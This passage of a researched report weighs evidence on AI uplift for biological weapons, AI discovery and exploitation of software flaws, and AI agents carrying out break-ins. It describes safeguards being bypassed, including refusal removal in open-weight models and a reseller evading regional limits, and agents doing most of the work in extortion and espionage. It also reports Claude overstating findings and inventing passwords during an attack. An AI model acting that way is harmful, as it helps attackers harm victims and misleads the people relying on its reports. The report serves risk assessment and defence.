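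The split exists because much of biology is useful for both good and bad purposes. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question, and a classifier given only the question has to treat them alike. If the company knows who is asking, it can let the researcher through. OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October, covers a life sciences model and includes arrangements for trust-based access. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the opposite adjustment, in which the model becomes more cautious with users the company has flagged as a possible risk.

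Vetting probably serves legitimate scientists better than one strict filter for everyone. But it relies on the company checking applicants well, and on approved laboratories securing their accounts and supervising their staff. A malicious employee at an approved laboratory would face fewer obstacles than a stranger using Fable.

### Models that anyone can download

All these safeguards require the developer to keep control of the model. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can download them without being vetted, run the model without classifiers or monitoring, and train it further until it stops refusing.

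OpenAI studied this problem before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology, as a skilled attacker might, and concluded that even this copy did not reach its High threshold. This test was more useful than counting refusals because it was designed for the case where an attacker removes them. However, it covered one model at one time, so the result does not show that the stronger downloadable models released since are also below the threshold. Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the training data. That is harder to undo than a refusal, but a model with web access might still find some of the material.

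Scientists also train specialised biological models on data such as genetic sequences. A developer might publish a paper about such a model but keep the weights private for safety. SecureBio tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra could rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers alone. The version without safeguards achieved between about 78 and 107 per cent of the published performance, depending on the task. If that holds for more dangerous tools, keeping the weights private may offer little protection once the method is public.

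The ratings of closed models give some warning of when open models will become a serious problem. According to Anthropic, a model that existed in September 2026 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. Once a downloadable model can do the same, anyone able to run it can get that help without going through the classifiers and vetting at Anthropic and OpenAI.

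## Trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous biology

A developer that declares its model has crossed a biological threshold is estimating how much the model would help a novice. An uplift trial tries to measure that help by giving one group of volunteers an AI model and the internet, and another group only the internet. Both groups attempt a harmless task that requires some of the skills needed to make a biological weapon, and researchers compare their success rates or the marks experts give their work.

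The researchers assign people to groups at random, which makes the groups likely to start out alike. If volunteers chose their own group, the more skilled ones might pick AI, and we could learn little about the model from their success. With only a handful of people in each group, though, one very skilled volunteer can still change the result.

### Written plans

In early trials, people planned an attack on paper. In early 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, found no statistically significant difference between plans that people wrote with AI models and plans they wrote with the internet alone. Its participants used ordinary public models, which sometimes refused to help. OpenAI ran a similar study with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, using a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than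 experts without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher than students without it, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

By 2025 the effect was clearer. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans with a detailed rubric. People who used the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. These results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter protections.

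A plan can score much higher and still be unworkable. Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies because a real attacker would also need materials, persistence and practical skill.

OpenAI relied more on expert opinion when it assessed ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It invited seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. The specialists rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and scientists from neighbouring fields, because they already had laboratory experience and judgement. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. The exercise had no control group, so these are informed guesses about how much the agent would help.

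In a later planning trial, part of Anthropic's 2026 testing of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates also scored higher with a model's help (0.64 out of 1) than with the internet alone (0.37). But graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

### Knowledge tests and work at a computer

Much of the alarm in 2025 came from tests of AI models on their own. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and others published in April 2025. Its questions cover practical problems that virologists meet in the laboratory, but exclude explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it identifies all the true ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question in their own specialities, and could consult any source except AI and their colleagues. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of the experts.

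Models have since moved much further ahead. In December 2026 SecureBio reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with its biological classifiers switched off, scored about 61 per cent, roughly three points more than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The expert baseline was 21.6 per cent. The new model did slightly better on a test about human pathogens, but worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. A version without biological safeguards scored 70 per cent on a task about evading the checks on DNA orders, down from 73 per cent for its predecessor. SecureBio saw no large jump overall. Models had already outscored most experts on such questions, so a few points either way probably make little difference to what a novice could do.

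A model's own score on biology problems doesn't measure how well people do when they use it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured that by giving novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks, usually just one each, either with AI or without it.

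The novices did better with AI on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test they scored 28 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it, while experts who had only the internet scored 22 per cent. The exception was a long virology exercise in which everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues think this removed much of AI's advantage, because nobody had to find the paper.

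Overall, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, or roughly 3.4-fold. Other writers often say it made novices 4.16 times more accurate, as does the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares right answers per wrong answer. The effect is large, and the 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, the value for no effect. However, only ten people took the written tests, so the size of the effect may depend on who they were.

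About 90 per cent of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. That conclusion seems too strong, because a test question gives a model less reason to refuse than an open request for a weapon does, and the companies have since added stricter filters.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest test of whether any of this carries over to physical work is a trial by Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, took part between June and August 2025. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions, working alone in a fully equipped laboratory.

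Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that scientists commonly use as a research tool. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

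Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, or 5.2 per cent, compared with five of the 76 without it, or 6.6 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an uplift ratio of 0.79, so people with AI were about a fifth less likely to finish. But so few people finished in either group that the ratio is very uncertain. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty uses the natural logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

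√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65.

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.22 to 2.83. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small numbers and got 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or more than doubling it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18.

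Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates than they observed, about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. In a separate survey they ran, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore weak evidence that AI makes no difference, but much better evidence that novices with mid-2025 models usually fail at this kind of work, since 73 of the 77 people with AI did not complete the core tasks in eight weeks.

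The partial results favour AI more. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, although it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them.

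The researchers also combined the data from all the tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind 1.42-fold, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86 per cent probability that the true effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. Taken as a whole, the trial still most likely points to a modest benefit.

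### Why strong test scores did not carry over

A written test describes the problem, whereas a novice at a laboratory bench may not notice that anything is wrong. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text. In Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, the virologist Gustavo Palacios compares viruses to Swiss watches, which an amateur could not take apart and put back together.

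Lack of hands-on skill cannot be the whole explanation, though. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot in which eight people did basic procedures. It found no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, with or without Claude. Some practical skills may be less of a barrier than people assumed, in which case better advice from a model would matter more.

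The models often gave poor advice where participants needed it most. To help with assembling DNA, they had to analyse genetic sequences and recommend specific materials, and they frequently got these wrong. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Novices may not know enough to spot such mistakes, as an expert might, or even to ask a useful follow-up question.

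OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent suggest that the format of a test can also make a model look more capable than it is. On multiple-choice questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, every model OpenAI tested outscored at least 80 per cent of experts with doctorates. When the models had to find and fix errors in laboratory procedures without a list of options, as someone working in a laboratory would, all of them scored below the median expert.

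Many participants also used the models badly. In the Active Site trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, even though the models could interpret images. In the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, the best model alone often beat novices who had a choice of models. On a test of molecular biology, it scored 49 per cent, while novices with AI scored 25 per cent. The novices were evidently rejecting good answers or prompting the models in ways that produced worse ones.

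More practice might narrow this gap, but using AI more does not seem to be enough. Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. The study could have missed a moderate relationship, and heavy use may sometimes mean that a person is stuck.

The laboratory and computer results also conflict less than the headlines suggest. The interval for the laboratory result extends to a 2.6-fold improvement, which is not very far below the 3.4-fold rise in accuracy on the computer tasks. A larger laboratory trial might find a real benefit that this one could not detect. That benefit would probably still be smaller than the one on digital tasks, because a model can supply much of a written answer but cannot do the physical work.

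### Newer models and trained scientists

The Active Site trial tested models that developers have since replaced several times. One of the people who ran it, writing for METR (2026), notes that companies launched four new frontier models while it was under way. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The same researcher recommends new trials about every six months, to check what can and cannot be learned from the faster tests. Adding another model to a trial costs relatively little once the researchers have recruited the participants.

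No published laboratory trial of similar size appears to have tested the models of late 2026. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which staff who had never done laboratory work attempted a routine task with bacteria. It had at most ten participants, so it provides little evidence about the size of any effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites evidence that current frontier models can accurately guide someone through recovering a live virus from made-to-order DNA. This is worrying evidence about the quality of the instructions, but it does not show whether a novice could follow them.

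Trials of novices may also miss the people whom AI helps most. A trained biologist can ask precise questions and notice wrong answers, and already has the practical skills that the Active Site volunteers lacked. But such a person also needs less help, so the measured improvement could be small even if the result were more dangerous. The METR article calls for researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, because these will be harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success in new research is hard to define in advance. Such trials would also need stricter oversight, because the participants might discover something dangerous.

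In 2025 researchers reported using AI to design viruses that infect only bacteria. According to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), a team at Stanford University reported in August 2026 that it had designed a synthetic virus with a different kind of generative AI from the chatbots in the uplift trials. These results show that AI can help design a new organism when skilled scientists choose the goal, make the candidates and test them. They do not show that a novice could do the same, or that anyone could design a virus that spreads among people.

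### Requests, suspicious research and real attacks

No completed biological attack has been publicly tied to help from AI. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of users had asked for such help since the summer of 2025. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought secondary-school biology students could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts. How many users meant to act on the answers is unknown, but it is probably far fewer than asked, since people who were curious or testing the safeguards would send similar messages.

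Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. In one, a company reselling access to Claude got round Anthropic's regional restrictions to serve virologists with a state-sponsored grant. They were doing gain-of-function research, which alters a pathogen in ways that may make it more dangerous. In another, a researcher redesigned toxins by computer for a national programme and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

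Such secrecy is suspicious, but scientists may have other reasons for it, and the same research can serve medicine or weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. In a passage that Bettelheim and Owens quote, it says the cases are evidence of sensitive research by state-linked groups that routinely evade its controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". The cases do show that people are using AI in research with possible weapons applications, which no trial with volunteers could establish.

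The record of attempted attacks is less clear. Ynetnews reports that police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician in 2025 on accusations of plotting for the Islamic State and trying to extract ricin, a poison, from castor beans. The New York Times raised the case while discussing how dangerous AI could become in the hands of people with technical training. Because the suspect was a physician and ricin is not infectious, even a proven link to AI would be weak evidence about the danger that the novice trials address.

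To establish a link, investigators would first need evidence that the suspect had consulted an AI model, such as chat records from the developer, files on a seized computer or a confession. They would then have to compare the model's answers with what the suspect did. The hardest part would be showing that the help made a difference, because the suspect might have found the same information elsewhere. In an uplift trial, researchers measure that difference with a control group, but a criminal case has none. Without one, investigators could look for a problem that the suspect had failed to solve for weeks and then solved soon after asking a model.

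Some links between AI and biological plots may never become public. Governments can keep the details of a plot secret, and a person who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no chat records with the model's developer. A failed attempt might never be noticed, though a large outbreak would be hard to miss.

Serious biological attacks are also so rare that their absence over a short period is weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that they happen once a decade on average. The chance of seeing none in two years is then about 82 per cent. If AI had doubled the rate, the chance would still be about 67 per cent, so two years without an attack would be only slight evidence against such a doubling.

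## AI finds software vulnerabilities in bulk

The evidence on software flaws is much clearer than the evidence on biological plots. When a model reports a flaw, anyone with a copy of the program can often check it in minutes, without volunteers, a control group or a laboratory. Researchers can also work on real software, such as browsers, because its makers want to fix the flaws. They have gone from a single notable discovery in 2024 to hundreds in one run in 2026.

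### How a model searches for flaws

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses the model to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet, and give the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code and identifies a possible flaw, such as a failure to check some data the program receives. It then runs the program to test for the flaw, adding extra code if necessary to show what is happening inside. If the test doesn't confirm the flaw, the model revises its hypothesis or tries another. It finally reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with a way to reproduce it.

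The model first rates every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain something interesting. A list of constants gets a 1, while code that handles data from the internet gets a 5. Many copies of the model then work at once, starting with the highest-rated files, each on a different file so that they don't all report the same flaw. Another copy then reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and important, which removes problems that would affect perhaps one user in a million.

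AI is well suited to finding vulnerabilities because running the program can show whether a suspected flaw is real. Language models often make confident mistakes, and in most kinds of work a person has to catch them. But many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes a part of the computer's memory that it should not touch, and programmers have tools that detect these errors as they happen. A wrong guess then wastes only computing time. If one in fifty of the flaws a model reports is real, a person would have to read fifty reports to find it without the automatic check, but only one with it. Anthropic sent Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, 112 bugs that an earlier model had found, and all of them were real.

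An older method, *fuzzing*, also confirms its results automatically. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of random inputs and watches for crashes, but it has little or no understanding of the code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the example of FFmpeg, a program that many online services use to process video. Automated tests had run one line of its code five million times without exposing a 16-year-old flaw there, which only a very strange video would trigger. A model that reads the code can work out what such a video must contain.

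A crash proves that a bug exists, but someone still has to judge how serious it is. Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn the FFmpeg flaw into a working attack. Security contractors who reviewed 198 of the model's reports agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of them.

Many other flaws cause no crash. A website may run smoothly while showing one patient another patient's records, and an automatic checker would need the rules on who may see which records to detect the problem. Carlini and colleagues concentrate on memory errors partly because these are easy to verify, so the large totals are better evidence about memory errors than about software security in general.

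### From one flaw to hundreds

In November 2024, Google announced that its AI agent, Big Sleep, had found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Google Project Zero (2024), the company's team for finding zero-days, believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding this kind of error in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed the error the day they learned of it, before it reached an official release, so no ordinary users were exposed.

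Big Sleep had a more limited task than later systems. Google gave it recent changes to SQLite and asked it to look for related problems that the developers might have missed. It found a flaw, which Google then tried and failed to find by fuzzing for 150 hours of processor time. Even so, the team thought a fuzzer built for a particular program would probably be at least as effective as the agent.

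DARPA, the research agency of the US military, tested the idea on a larger scale with its AI Cyber Challenge. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final, in which systems from seven teams ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers had planted flaws in real open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. They wrote most of the flaws for the competition, so that the models could not have seen them in training. A repair, or patch, earned up to six points and proof of a flaw up to two, because repairs help developers more.

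The teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 per cent. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task, which presumably excludes the time teams spent building their systems. After the final, DARPA paid the teams to continue on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 more flaws by March 2026.

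These systems were elaborate, and most combined language models with fuzzing. In 2026 general-purpose models began to find large numbers of flaws with much less help. On 5 February, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software with little or no prompting. Anthropic had validated the flaws itself. TechRadar quotes the company as saying that it had begun to report them and was seeing the first patches, so the software's maintainers had not yet confirmed the total.

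Mozilla's severity ratings are stronger evidence because Mozilla is responsible for the code. In two weeks, Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, note that 14 is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

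On 7 April, Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine over a network. The thousand runs that found it cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. The ability came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, much as *AI 2027* had predicted, so other companies' models will probably also get better at hacking as they get better at programming.

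Outsiders could check little of this at first, because the maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. For some of them, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document, which will let it prove later that it had the document in April. The total also relies on projection, since the contractors had reviewed only 198 reports. By May, Anthropic was reporting 271 flaws in Firefox alone and thousands of severe ones across more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation*.

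OpenAI's numbers rose even faster. In June its results included 24 exploits for the Linux kernel (The Hacker News, 2026). An *exploit* is working code or steps that use a flaw, and the kernel is the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. On 4 November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated system that had validated 948 Linux flaws and written a patch for each, in a single run costing $1.2 million. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at about $1,280 per flaw. All 948 flaws let someone with ordinary access to a machine take full control of it, so an attacker would first have to get that access some other way.

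The next day OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work, to a small group of approved customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) summarises the company's results. The model had reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built exploits for 948 of them. It had also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high-severity, and shown that 30 known ones were worse than people had thought. Mozilla soon began releasing fixes.

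It is less clear how many of the Linux flaws were new. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* that people were publicly discussing a third of them. If others had found that third independently, about 630 of the 948 flaws would be new. But the discussion may have been about OpenAI's own reports. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA says in *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) that the company had passed 304 critical findings to Linux developers, which is also about a third of the total.

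Each company chose its own targets and budget, so comparisons are more informative when two models take the same test. The table includes results from OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), which used hacking-contest puzzles, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation that used real software and hardware with no planted flaws.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model | Source |
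|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking-contest puzzles solved | GPT-5: 27% | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: 76% | OpenAI |
| Exploits built for Firefox flaws | Claude Opus 4.6: 2 | Claude Mythos Preview: 181 | Carlini and colleagues |
| Exploits built for Linux flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol: 166 | GPT-6 Cyber: 948 | Bot Mutiny |
| Hard tasks on real systems | GPT-5.6 Sol: 17% | GPT-6 Astra: 39% | Irregular |

The Firefox comparison is the most striking because it covers only about two months of releases. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws, but it almost never built an exploit without help, and building exploits is the harder part of an attacker's job. Carlini and colleagues also say that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. This is an anecdote, and the engineers were presumably good programmers, but it suggests larger uplift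 for amateurs than the laboratory trials in biology found, perhaps because the model can do the whole job itself.

### OpenAI's cyber ratings

In December 2025 OpenAI said it was preparing as though each new model might reach the High level in cybersecurity. It first applied that rating in February 2026, as a precaution, to the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Six months later Astra became the first model for which OpenAI could not rule out the higher Critical level.

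A model can reach Critical either by exploiting zero-days in many well-defended systems on its own, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that Astra had "reached" critical hacking abilities, a stronger claim than OpenAI had made.

Days later OpenAI offered vetted defenders another model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it still placed below Critical. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that this model completed 95 per cent of a set of sensitive security requests, compared with 2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap probably reflects fewer refusals rather than greater skill, because OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on GPT-5.6 Sol and trained it specifically to refuse less.

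OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber a Critical rating on 5 November, and gave GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol the same rating twelve days later. GPT-6 Cyber is a specialised model for approved users, but the other two are general-purpose. Their ratings came about nine months after the first High rating.

The Linux run supports the Critical rating fairly well. Linux is among the most closely examined programs in the world, and OpenAI's agents found and exploited hundreds of flaws in it. But the definition of Critical calls for exploits in many well-defended systems, and these exploits work only for someone who already has access to the machine. Irregular's results also suggest that the GPT-6 generation has limits. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on every set of tests, but neither solved any challenge in the hardest category, Elite.

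Sceptics can check more of this than of a biological rating, because testing shows whether an exploit works, and Linux and Firefox developers can see the evidence. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet repeat the full Linux run, but the patches will show roughly how many of the 948 flaws were real.

### Whether defenders or attackers gain

On the four-stage scale, AI discovery of software flaws has moved from tests into use, since developers are shipping fixes for flaws that models found. So far, mostly defenders are using it. Whether it makes people safer depends on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws they find and on what attackers do with similar models.

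Defenders have some advantages. They have the source code and can search it before a release, and a flaw is useless to attackers once everyone has installed the repair. In 2025 Big Sleep helped stop an attack. Google Cloud says the company combined the agent with intelligence about a critical SQLite flaw known only to attackers, and fixed the flaw just before they were going to use it.

AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it, through Project Glasswing, to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It committed up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In October it replaced this arrangement with three tiers of access for security professionals. OpenAI has an equivalent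 programme called Daybreak, and its *GPT‑6 Cyber* reports that the company trained its model to stay within the limits that a researcher sets.

Attackers have an advantage because they may need only one flaw. If a program contains 1,000 serious flaws and defenders repair 800, an attacker can still look for the other 200. The repairs would help much more if attackers' models tended to find the same flaws as defenders' models, because the 800 easiest to find would be gone and the rest might be hard to find. There is little public evidence on how much attackers' and defenders' findings overlap.

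Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage eventually, as they did with fuzzing, which also alarmed people when it was new. They concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly. Their long-term optimism is reasonable for software that has paid staff and updates itself, such as a web browser, but less so for a medical device that nobody has updated in ten years.

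#### The burden on maintainers

Finding flaws used to be the slow part of security work. Now the slow part is handling the reports. The maintainers of open-source software, often a few volunteers, have to read and confirm each report, write or review a patch, and check that it breaks nothing else. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says that many maintainers already have more reports to sort through but no more time to do it. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) warns that models will soon produce a "firehose of bug reports". Trail of Bits, a security firm that came second in DARPA's contest, is working with OpenAI to help more than 30 projects, so it has a stake in the problem but also direct experience of it.

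Some reports are also worthless. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. In January 2026 he ended the project's bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, after a flood of poor reports, many written with AI. Fewer than one in twenty of the reports curl received in 2025 described a real vulnerability.

Anthropic's perfect record with the 112 Firefox bugs is consistent with this, because Anthropic ran the code first and had people review the results, whereas a person hoping for a reward can ask a chatbot for a vulnerability and submit whatever it writes. When submitters skip those checks, the maintainer has to do them. DARPA was more lenient than a tired volunteer would be. Under its scoring rules, a team lost only about 6 per cent of its score on a challenge if half its submissions were wrong.

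Even accurate reports can overwhelm a project. Anthropic commits to publishing the details behind its hashes no later than 135 days after it reports a flaw. A small project that received 100 serious reports at once and could properly fix five a week would need 140 days, so the last few flaws could become public before it had fixed them. Companies can reduce a project's backlog by delaying reports, as Anthropic does while its contractors check them, but the flaws remain unfixed during the delay.

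AI can also write patches for the flaws it reports. In DARPA's final, teams submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes and repaired about four in five of the planted flaws they had found. OpenAI sends suggested patches with its Linux findings and says the maintainers are moving quickly. Such patches probably save a good deal of work, but someone who understands the program still has to approve each one.

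#### The time between a repair and an attack

Publishing a patch creates a risk, because attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was and then look for machines that haven't installed it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, explain that much real damage comes from *N-days*, flaws that are already public but that many users have not yet patched. Every patch that a model helps to produce therefore gives attackers useful information until people install it.

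Models make such clues easier to use. SecurityWeek reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview can build an exploit for a known flaw within hours or even minutes. Publicly available models could also build working exploits when their safeguards were off, so keeping the best model private does not remove the danger.

Installation is far slower. *The Shrinking Security Margin*, by the newsletter writer rokosbas, follows a serious Linux flaw called DirtyClone. Developers fixed it in the main version of the kernel on 21 May 2026. When a security firm published a working exploit 35 days later, on 25 June, many of the organisations that package Linux for users had still not released the fix. The firm published its exploit as a demonstration to warn people, but a criminal could have built one from the same patch. One case can't show what is typical, but this one shows that users can wait a month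 before they have an update to install.

Organisations have good reasons to test patches before installing them, even though testing slows their response to new vulnerabilities, because a bad update can stop the systems it is supposed to protect. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations.

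*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) found only an indirect link between the outages and AI. Organisations were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had discovered, and hurried patching can cause faults. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the National Security Agency's outage. Microsoft said its own outage was unrelated to AI. Neither the government nor the companies had evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused any of them.

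## Break-ins carried out by AI agents

In early 2024 there was little sign that attackers were getting more than advice from AI. That February OpenAI said it had closed the accounts of five government-linked hacking groups that had used its models to look up public information, translate documents and find errors in code. OpenAI thought the models had added little to what such groups could already do. A hacker using a chatbot this way still has to act on its answers, while an agent can take the next step itself, check whether it worked and try something else.

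### From adviser to operator

In 2025, Anthropic published the first detailed accounts of agents doing the hacking. Its August *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. Claude helped break into networks, chose which files to take and studied the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand. The campaign hit at least 17 organisations in about a month, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. The Japan Times (2025) reports ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency, though any payments may have been far smaller.

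Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that one person with an agent could now do what might once have taken a team. That is plausible, but the number of victims doesn't prove it. In 2023 the criminal gang Clop stole data from more than 2,000 organisations without an AI agent, by exploiting a single flaw in a file-transfer program.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the second case, an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) lists the roughly 30 targets as technology, finance and chemical companies and government bodies. Anthropic confirmed that the attackers got into a handful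 of them. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign to make the main decisions.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. For instance, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

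Outside researchers doubted parts of this account. Dan Tentler, a security specialist quoted in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (Goodin, 2025), did not believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, said the attackers had invented nothing new. Goodin also asked how useful the automation was if so few of the break-ins succeeded. Soon after publication, Anthropic corrected its claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second. It had meant thousands in total, often several per second.

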